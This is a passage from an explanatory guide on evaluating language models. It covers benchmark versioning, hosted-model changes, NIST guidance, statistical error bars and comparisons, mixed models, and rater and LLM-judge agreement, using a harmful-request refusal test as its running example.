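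They also changed their version numbers to show users what to do after an update. If the first number changes, old results are out of date and evaluators must rerun the test. If the second changes, they can keep the old answers but must mark them again. If the third changes, the old scores still stand. Other benchmark developers should do the same. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. The ranking of the agents barely changed, so the version matters most to someone who has set a pass mark.

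### When a hosted model changes or disappears

The provider of a hosted model can change it without telling evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may compress a model, limit how much text it can read or misconfigure it, and that the average score may not reveal this. It suggests running a few items first and investigating any large difference from published results. This check can mislead, because the published results may come from a different model. Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks* describes how, in 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters in LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes, and released a different version.

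Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can produce new outputs from it. If the assessor saved the raw outputs, others can still check the scoring by having a better judge rescore them.

The judge is often a hosted model too. An assessor who has to replace it should have the old and new judges mark the same saved answers while both are available. Otherwise, if the rate later changes, nobody can tell whether the model being tested or the judge caused it.

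Saved outputs also help with models that are still available. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared individual answers with HELM's published records, which revealed two problems that an average would have hidden. In one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different test examples because other software had changed the row order. In another, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained blank answers that had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

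### What the official guides recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the international network's guide still cites the draft.

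Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes the draft's recommendations for running and reporting evaluations. The draft recommends that evaluators design a protocol and document its settings, track results and look for bugs. For reporting, it recommends that they share the details, consider publishing results for individual items, and qualify their claims. It treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment supports most of the draft but argues that it is too relaxed about repeated runs. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repetition should be a basic requirement, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time.

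The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft and gives outside evaluators more specific advice. It advises them to start with small trial runs, keep the logs of both the model and the judge, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. If they adjust their prompts, they should use separate sets of items for the adjustments and the final score. The network suggests 70–80% for the adjustments and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point. With 200 requests, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final score, so an assessor might need to write more.

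The network also distinguishes between standardising how evaluators elicit answers from a model and standardising how they score them. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, but elicitation depends on the aim. An evaluator who wants to know how two models respond to the same requests should give both identical prompts. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, identical prompts can mislead, because a prompt that works well for one may work poorly for the other. The evaluator should then tailor the prompts to each model and report how much effort went into each model's prompts.

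Using the same scoring method for every model is a sensible rule, but whether a method works can depend on the prompt and the model. Verma scored one model on MMLU by looking at the probabilities of the four letters at the start of its reply. With a chat-style prompt, the model got 21.1%, which is worse than guessing, because the letter didn't reliably come first. Three other combinations of prompt and scoring method gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. The size of this problem varied widely between models, so applying the first method to all of them would have been consistent but unfair. Before relying on a shared scoring method, evaluators should check by hand that it works with each model's way of answering.

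The network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is also narrower than its title suggests. It excludes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and how they tend to behave, as well as most issues specific to agents. The tool in the running example is a refusal test, so it falls outside the guide's scope. The advice on logs and settings still applies, but an assessor couldn't truthfully say that the guide covers the whole test.

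### A shared format for results

Even careful records are hard to compare if each harness saves them in a different format. *Every Eval Ever*, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, offers a common file format that records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the scores mean. A second file can hold every prompt and answer. The project provides converters for lm-eval, HELM and Inspect, and its public collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

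The format separates results that look alike but measure different things. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. One program reported 5.47 for Llama 2 7B, and another reported 8.79 on the same text. The model's total error was the same, but the first program averaged it over tokens and the second over words.

The format also records whether a model's developer or an outsider ran the test, which auditors will want to know. It marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults. But it can't recover information that nobody saved. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that it can show that two results disagree but not always why, and that it depends on companies and researchers choosing to contribute.

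### Does a shared harness spread shared errors?

A mistake in a shared harness affects everyone who uses it. The old lm-eval code lowered the scores of all the LLaMA models on Hugging Face's ranking, and of the many models built from them. If a popular harness adopted the judge that does not account for disclaimers, every laboratory that used it would report the same misleading 10%.

Defenders of shared harnesses reply that separate scripts contain errors too, and that outsiders can rarely inspect them. With lm-eval, anyone could read the code, volunteers found the cause, and one correction fixed the problem for everyone who updated. Hugging Face concluded from the episode that comparing models across papers would be impossible without open, standard harnesses.

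This is a good argument for making a harness public, but a weaker argument for having everyone use the same one. People noticed the LLaMA problem because Meta had used different code and published a different score. If Meta had used lm-eval instead, the scores would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look for a problem.

An assessor can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running the full test in a shared harness and then checking part of it with separately written code. In the running example, a colleague could write a short script that sends 50 of the requests and has a different judge mark the answers, without copying the first judge's instructions. If the two versions disagree, the saved outputs will usually show why.

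## Working out how uncertain a score is

Suppose the colleague's script gives a rate of 14% on its 50 requests, while the main tool gave 10% on all 200. The gap may come from a bug in one of the programs or from chance. To tell which is more likely, the assessor needs to know how much a rate can vary by chance, and that depends on what the rate is supposed to describe.

### Two questions that one score can answer

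The 10% could describe the 200 requests in the test or estimate the result for the many similar requests that users might send. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate these two meanings. They call a model's performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy".

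The best estimate is 10% both for the 200 requests in the test and for all similar requests, but the second estimate has wider error bars. On the fixed set of 200, the rate can change only because the model answers the same request differently from run to run. The estimate for all similar requests also depends on which 200 were in the test. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

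Sometimes only performance on the fixed set matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. But a company that cites the 10% as evidence about its future users is making a claim that goes beyond the fixed set, so it needs the wider error bars.

### The error bar on a single rate

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one when only chance separates them. For n independent items with one answer each, and a measured rate p, the usual estimate is:

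standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) = 2.1 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. If many assessors each drew their own 200 requests and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. A company that had promised to stay below 12% could not claim to have shown it with an estimate of 10%, because the interval extends above 12%.

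This formula works poorly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids both problems, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 20 out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, so the choice of formula hardly matters here, but it would matter for a test with 20 items.

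Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Arawjo (2026) warns against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

All these intervals assume that the items were drawn at random from a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, admits that this population is hypothetical. Nobody has a list of all harmful requests, so the 200 are just the ones their writer thought of. The intervals account for chance variation in which items are drawn, but not for the bias that results if, for example, the writer knows a lot about fraud and little about chemistry.

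### What more runs can reduce

Running each request several times and averaging the marks gives a more precise rate, but only up to a point. With n items and K runs of each, the variance (the square of the standard error) has two parts:

variance of the average = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × K)

B is the between-item variance, which is large when some items have much higher rates than others. W is the within-item variance, which is large when the same item gets different marks on different runs. If a claim covers only the items in the test, the assessor drops the B term. Running each item more times reduces the W term, but only adding items reduces the B term.

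Suppose 40 of the 200 requests get a harmful answer half the time and the other 160 never do. The overall rate is 10%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. The table shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the rate, in percentage points.

| Test | For the requests in the test | For all similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests, 1 run | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
| 200 requests, 10 runs | ±1.0 | ±2.9 |
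| 200 requests, 100 runs | ±0.3 | ±2.8 |
| 2,000 requests, 1 run | ±1.0 | ±1.3 |

Going from 10 runs to 100 requires 18,000 more answers and barely improves the estimate of the score across all similar requests. Writing 1,800 new requests would improve it far more, though it may cost more than rerunning the old ones.

An assessor can easily understate or overstate the uncertainty. Treating 10 runs of 200 requests as 2,000 independent answers gives ±1.3, when the correct figure is ±2.9. If the assessor only cares about these 200 requests, using the usual formula on a single run gives ±4.2 instead of ±3.1. When NIST estimated benchmark accuracy, it found that the usual formula overstated the uncertainty in this second way.

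Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make the runs agree, because this can turn within-item variance into between-item variance. If 20 of the 40 unstable requests always got a harmful answer at temperature 0 and the other 20 never did, the interval for all similar requests would still be ±4.2, and more runs could not narrow it.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or its interval has stopped changing. In the institute's tests, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when a model's estimated success rate falls below 1%, because evaluators may be looking for a single rare success.

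### Comparing two models

A second model gives 14 harmful answers to the same 200 requests, a rate of 7%. If the assessor has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference combines the errors of both rates:

standard error of the difference = √(2.1² + 1.8²) = 2.8 points

The first model's rate is 3 points higher, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points lower to 8.5 points higher. Since the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is safer.

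The assessor can do better by comparing the marks request by request:

| | Second model harmful | Second model harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First model harmful** | 8 | 12 |
| **First model harmless** | 6 | 174 |

Some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer from any model. A paired comparison cancels out this shared variation by using the difference between the two marks on each request. This reduces the standard error to 2.1 points and makes the interval about a quarter narrower, but the interval still includes zero, running from 1.1 points lower to 7.1 points higher.

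The assessor can quickly check whether chance could explain the difference by comparing it with tosses of a fair coin. The models got different marks on 18 requests, and the first did worse on 12 of them. Eighteen tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time. The split would have to be 14 to 4 or more uneven to bring that below the customary 5%. The result therefore doesn't show that the first model is less safe, but the assessor shouldn't report that the models are equally safe either, because the first could still be 7 points worse.

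The same two rates can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose both models gave harmful answers to the same 14 requests, and the first also failed on another 6. The rates are again 10% and 7%, but the first model now did worse on all six requests where the two differed, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Readers who see only the totals can't tell which case they are looking at, so evaluators need to publish the mark for each item.

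Pairing can detect smaller differences when evaluators also average over several runs. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, a difference is significant only if it is at least about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that, in paired comparisons on many tests, noise between runs was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so repeated runs often help more with comparing models than with estimating one model's rate.

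### When items are not independent

The 200 requests may contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose the writer thought of 20 crimes and worded each one in 10 ways. A model that helps with one wording will often help with the others. Statisticians measure this by the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows when items come in groups of m:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

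Here ρ is the correlation between marks on items from the same group. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 requests give as much information as about 54 independent ones. The interval widens from ±4.2 to ±8.0 points, so the true rate could be from 2% to 18%.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for groups of related questions. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

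*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the problem with GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The usual intervals stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised that share only to 85%, because 10 templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. Qiu brought it close to 95% by estimating ρ from earlier results on other problems and widening the intervals to match.

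### Many comparisons and small gaps

Even a correct test sometimes gives false alarms. If an assessor compares every pair among 10 equally safe models, about two of the 45 comparisons will look significant at the 5% level by chance. An assessor who compares just two equally safe models in 10 separate categories of harm, also at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference.

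Corrections make each comparison pass a stricter test. Holm's method requires the smallest of the 45 p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ 45, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05 ÷ 44, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies either method to every pair of models, including those a user might leave out of the report. The correction fails if the assessor makes 45 comparisons but corrects for only the three that looked interesting.

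Before the test, the assessor can also work out how many items it needs. Miller's formula, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, comes to:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) ÷ gap²

In the running example, the variance of the differences is 0.089, so detecting a gap of 3 points would take 7.85 × 0.089 ÷ 0.03², or about 780 requests. A gap half as large would take four times as many. The existing 200 requests can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points. In Miller's example, a typical question-answering test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap. Many specialised safety tests are much smaller, so they can detect large differences between models but not small ones.

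### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a third model gives no harmful answers in 100 trials. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of 100 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% when p is 1%, and 5% when p is about 3%. The assessor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, but can't claim that the model never gives harmful answers.

The general shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n. The rule is well established in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial.

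The rule shows how little small tests reveal about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model whose true rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving none in a test of 313 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts. At the same rate, a model that answers a million such requests a day would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

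The 100 trials must also be independent. If they were 10 requests sent 10 times each, and the model always treats a given request the same way, the assessor effectively has only 10 trials, and the upper limit rises from 3% to 26%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the upper limit for the original 100 trials doubles to 6%.

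### Mixed models in plain terms

The methods so far mostly work with averages. A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) instead describes how each answer came about. In its simplest form, the chance p that an AI system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier and falls to 27% if it is one unit harder. The logarithm keeps p between 0% and 100%, which a straight line would not do.

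The GLMM is "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. Evaluators choose the AI systems deliberately, so the model estimates each system's ability separately, as a fixed effect. It treats the questions as random draws from a larger population (random effects) and estimates how widely their difficulties vary. Averaging p over that range of difficulties gives the generalized accuracy.

GLMMs can also share information between groups of items, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the running example has only two requests about biological weapons, and the model gives a harmful answer to both, for a raw rate of 100%. A GLMM that groups requests by category would give a lower estimate, because such a high rate is unlikely given the results for the other 198 requests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends Bayesian versions of these models, partly because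 they remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Pooling usually improves accuracy, but an assessor should also report the two raw results, since the most dangerous category may really be different.

Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The GLMMs' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower intervals.

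On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers had also labelled each question's difficulty, from undergraduate to expert level, but these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a model that answers the "expert" questions correctly will also answer the ones labelled easier.

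The GLMMs could also separate the variance between repeated runs of the same question from the variance between questions. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

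### When the assumptions fail

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the simple model's assumption that a question is equally hard for every AI system after allowing for ability. If one chat model complies with harmful requests about chemistry and another with harmful requests about fraud, a single difficulty value for each request can't describe both models. Leaked answers cause the same problem because they make a question easier only for the models that had access to them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that adding up separate effects in this way may understate how much the result depends on the combination of task and model.

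GLMMs also usually assume that difficulties follow a bell curve and that answers are independent once the GLMM has accounted for ability and difficulty. Ten wordings of the same crime would break the second assumption unless the GLMM includes a term for the crime. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but this takes plenty of data. The running example, with two models and one run each, has too little data to estimate 200 difficulties well. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* advises evaluators to fit several kinds of statistical model. If these differ on the main source of variation, the benchmark has too little data to identify it.

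Most published intervals also leave out uncertainty from the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wordings, like questions, as random draws, so that the error bar covers other wordings the evaluator might have used. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

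Changing the judge can reverse a significant result. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had different language models mark whether the same medical answers told the patient to seek care. One judge found this advice significantly more often in answers to patients who gave few details, and another found it significantly less often. Every interval for the running example, apart from the 6% limit, assumes the judge's marks are correct.

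## Measuring whether raters and LLM judges agree

The most direct way to check the judge's marks is to have a person mark the same 200 answers without seeing them. If the two agree on 180 answers, the assessor could report 90% agreement, but that figure alone doesn't show that the judge can identify harmful answers. If the person found 20 harmful answers, a judge that marked everything harmless without reading it would also get 90%.

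### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Two raters who nearly always give the same mark will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each marked the same number of items harmful but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when their agreement equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower.

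Suppose a person and an LLM judge both mark 10 answers harmful and 170 harmless, and disagree on another 20, with each marking 10 of those harmful. They agree on 90% of the 200 answers. Each has marked 10% of the answers harmful, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If they instead agreed that 90 answers were harmful and 90 harmless, and split the other 20 the same way, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

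| Case | Both harmful | Only the person says harmful | Only the judge says harmful | Both harmless | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few harmful answers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Many harmful answers | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Judge passes disclaimers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 160 | 90% | 0.62 |

The last row compares a person who spots all 40 harmful answers with the judge that passes any answer opening with a disclaimer. Kappa is higher there than in the top row, although the judge reports half the true rate. In the top row, the person and the judge both report 10% because their disagreements cancel out, but they agree on only 10 of the 30 answers that either of them marked harmful. An assessor can't tell from kappa alone whether a rate is too low, so the four counts should always appear with it.

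Kappa also depends on how often the model being tested gives harmful answers. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and correctly passes 90% of harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.80 when half of the model's answers are harmful but 0.59 when a tenth are. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, so comparing kappas from different tests can mislead. Kappa also has sampling error. With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.24 to 0.65.

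In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write conversations between patients and clinicians, then asked clinicians whether each one contained the medical recommendation it was meant to contain. Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores to 97.05% of the conversations, but kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation got full marks, and when one group marked a conversation down, the other was no more likely than usual to do the same. Tan and colleagues fairly attribute the low kappa to the lack of variety in the scores. The clinicians may have been excellent raters, but there were too few bad conversations to test whether they would recognise one.

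### Choosing a statistic for the marks

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories, and it weights all disagreements equally. Other kinds of ratings need different statistics.

| Marks | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, categories with no order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered grades such as A to F | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, categories, the same number of marks for each item | Fleiss's kappa |
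| Any number of raters, with some marks missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |

Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the common squared weights, a disagreement between grades A and B counts as 1 and one between A and D counts as 9. The choice of weights changes the result, so the assessor has to report the weights. Fleiss's kappa lets different people rate different items, which suits large projects that share the work among many raters. Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three and works with categories, ordered grades or numbers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

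The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, much like reliability in classical test theory. It comes in several versions. If one rater always scores companies 10 points lower than another, the gap lowers the "absolute agreement" version but not the "consistency" version. Consistency is enough for ranking companies, but applying a pass mark requires absolute agreement. The assessor must also say whether the figure describes one rater or an average of several. If single raters have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8.

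Researchers often attach labels to kappa values. On one common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Liu and colleagues note that many researchers accept 0.60 as good agreement, while others ask for at least 0.80. These cut-offs are conventions and don't account for the consequences of a wrong mark.

### How closely LLM judges match people

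In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. They rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from a user and collected replies from four chat models. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Their answers had a kappa of 0.80, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Three language models then answered the same 448 questions.

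| Judge | Kappa with the settled human marks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

Agreement varied widely between the questions behind these averages. Gemini matched the human marks perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or expanded on the delusion. An assessor concerned mainly with the second question would be wrong to rely on the 0.74 average.

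Combining questions can also inflate kappa. Suppose the right answer to one question is nearly always yes and to another nearly always no. A judge that gave those answers without reading the replies would have a kappa near zero on each question but a high kappa on the two combined.

The two human raters had no clinical training, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "Clinically-Validated". Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, so the study shows how well LLM judges match lay people who follow clinicians' criteria. Clinicians might have marked some replies differently.

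Tan and colleagues used clinicians and medical students to check their judge, GPT-4o. They report kappas of 0.84 for whether a model had spotted a recommendation, 0.62 for whether it had named the right guideline, and 0.70 for whether its advice followed the recommendation. But the human raters could give half marks and the judge could not, and the kappas leave out every item with half marks. This removed about 44% of the items for following the recommendation, so the 0.70 describes how well the judge agrees with people only on cases they found clear. When the omitted items are included, the published proportions give a kappa below 0.3 if those items count as following the recommendation, or just under 0.5 if they count as not following it.

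Prandi and colleagues tested three language models on their 597 expert-labelled questions to choose the judge for their count of questions relevant to the EU's code. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the expert labels with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These figures are slightly too high because the team used the same questions to choose the model and to measure its agreement. Testing the chosen model on fresh questions would have avoided this. The team also had experts independently label a fifth of the sample to check their agreement with each other, but the result isn't in the paper's main text.

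The rare categories are a bigger problem. The chosen model found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities among nearly 195,000. At that rate, a sample of 597 would have about a 5% chance of containing one or more. The kappa of 0.75 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model can recognise such questions, although the gap in coverage was one of the study's main findings.

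### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

An assessor without time to mark answers by hand might use several judges and treat poor agreement between them as a warning. In a study of medical answers by Liu and colleagues, three small language models (7 to 13 billion parameters) served as judges, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.118. One pair gave the same mark to 97.58% of the answers on whether they suggested laboratory tests or a specialist, but had a kappa of 0.000 because nearly all the marks were "no". The same pair agreed on only 16.42% of the answers on whether they told the patient to seek care, because the Llama model marked almost every answer "yes". Larger models would probably agree more often, but an assessor using only one of these judges would not have known that another would give mostly opposite marks.

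Good agreement is weaker evidence because judges can share a mistake, such as passing every answer that opens with a disclaimer. Shared mistakes are likely among language models because they learn from similar text, and some learn from each other's outputs.

Shared mistakes also limit what a majority vote can achieve. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. In the psychosis study, voting did no better than the best single judge. Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges worsened the result, and they cite other studies in which voting helped.

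Human raters can share mistakes too. Two people without chemistry training might both dismiss an answer as harmless jargon when a chemist would recognise it as a working recipe. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but whether the marks are right depends on who the raters are and on the rubric's criteria.

Researchers have found several biases that make a judge's marks depend on something other than the quality of the answer:

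- **Position.** A judge comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first.
- **Length.** Many judges prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing.
- **Self-preference.** A judge may favour answers from its own model family. Reese and colleagues avoided this by using judges that had not written any of the replies.
- **Leniency.** Judges often give the benefit of the doubt. In one of Tan and colleagues' cases, the guideline recommended a particular cancer drug, and GPT-4o gave credit to a reply that mentioned only "immunotherapy".
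- **Sensitivity to wording.** Small changes in the judge's instructions can change its marks.

A judge's bias can also vary between tasks. When Tan and colleagues' human raters gave half marks for spotting a recommendation, GPT-4o gave full marks about 80% of the time, compared with 43% when the raters gave half marks for following one. An assessor can check for some of these biases without human marks, by swapping the order of two answers, padding one with empty sentences or rewording the instructions. If the marks change, the judge has a problem, but a judge that passes all these checks may still be consistently wrong.

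### People who score companies

Experts also act as raters when they score AI companies on their safety policies or openness. Published scorecards use these raters in very different ways, and readers can rarely tell how much a score would differ if someone else had given it.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two authors independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. All the authors then discussed the disagreements. This design is strong because researchers can measure agreement before the scorers influence each other.

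The two raters agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". They do not report kappa. If each rater gave a positive score about 53% of the time, the average in the final results, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.5, which is only "moderate" on the usual scale.

The raters disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators for the average company. In the final ranking, OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. The discussions probably corrected many mistakes, but a different pair of raters could easily have ranked these four differently. The gap between OpenAI and Apple, which met four, is far too large for a change of raters to explain. Much of the disagreement arose because some of the promises are vague, such as "protecting children".

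*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria, with seven possible scores from 0% to 100%. One researcher gave the initial scores on three of the four main topics, and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two more researchers reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were "minimal". The description of the method includes no agreement statistic, and this process could hardly have produced a meaningful one, because a reviewer who sees a score of 50% and the reasons for it will often accept it, even if they would have given 25% when starting from scratch.

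The researchers divided the work by topic, so if the one who scored governance was more generous than the one who scored the rest, companies would seem better at governance than at analysing risks. The reviewers checked that scores were consistent between companies, which doesn't rule this out. Comparing two companies on the same topic is safer, but small gaps still mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would close that gap.

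SaferAI also helped write the policy of one of the companies it scored, G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but raters who helped write a policy know what a vague sentence was meant to convey and may score it more generously than an outsider would. Having outsiders score G42 would have been an easy way to check for this bias. The team did publish over 100,000 words of reasoning covering all 780 scores, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the quotation behind it and score it again.

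Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem that rater agreement can't reveal. The plan was to score 13 companies on 100 indicators using reports that the companies wrote about themselves. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not supply one, so the team gathered the information itself, with AI agents helping to search, and contacted companies to clarify their practices. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend heavily on the effort a company puts in.

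The index measures disclosure, so it is partly meant to reward effort. But some of the gap could come from searchers missing information that a company's own staff would have found. Two raters given the same incomplete file would agree that the information was missing. The team could estimate the effect of missed information by compiling its own file on a company that wrote a report, then scoring both the file and the report.

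### A procedure for checking the marks

These studies suggest a procedure that an assessor could use for people, LLM judges or both.

1. **Write the rubric.** Define each mark and give examples near the boundary. In the running example, raters need to know whether a disclaimer matters (it shouldn't) and whether a recipe that wouldn't work counts as harmful. Narrow questions usually produce better agreement. Reese and colleagues describe a study by Moore et al. that wrote a separate yes-or-no question for each test message, in which two human raters had a kappa of 0.96. In another, by Park et al., judges used broad criteria and a 10-point scale and hardly agreed with people at all. The drawback of very specific questions is that somebody has to write new ones for every new test.
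2. **Train the raters.** Have them practise on answers that are not part of the test, discuss their disagreements, and fix any unclear wording. Reese and colleagues set aside three of their 19 cases for this. The rubric should not change after that, or early and late marks will follow different rules.
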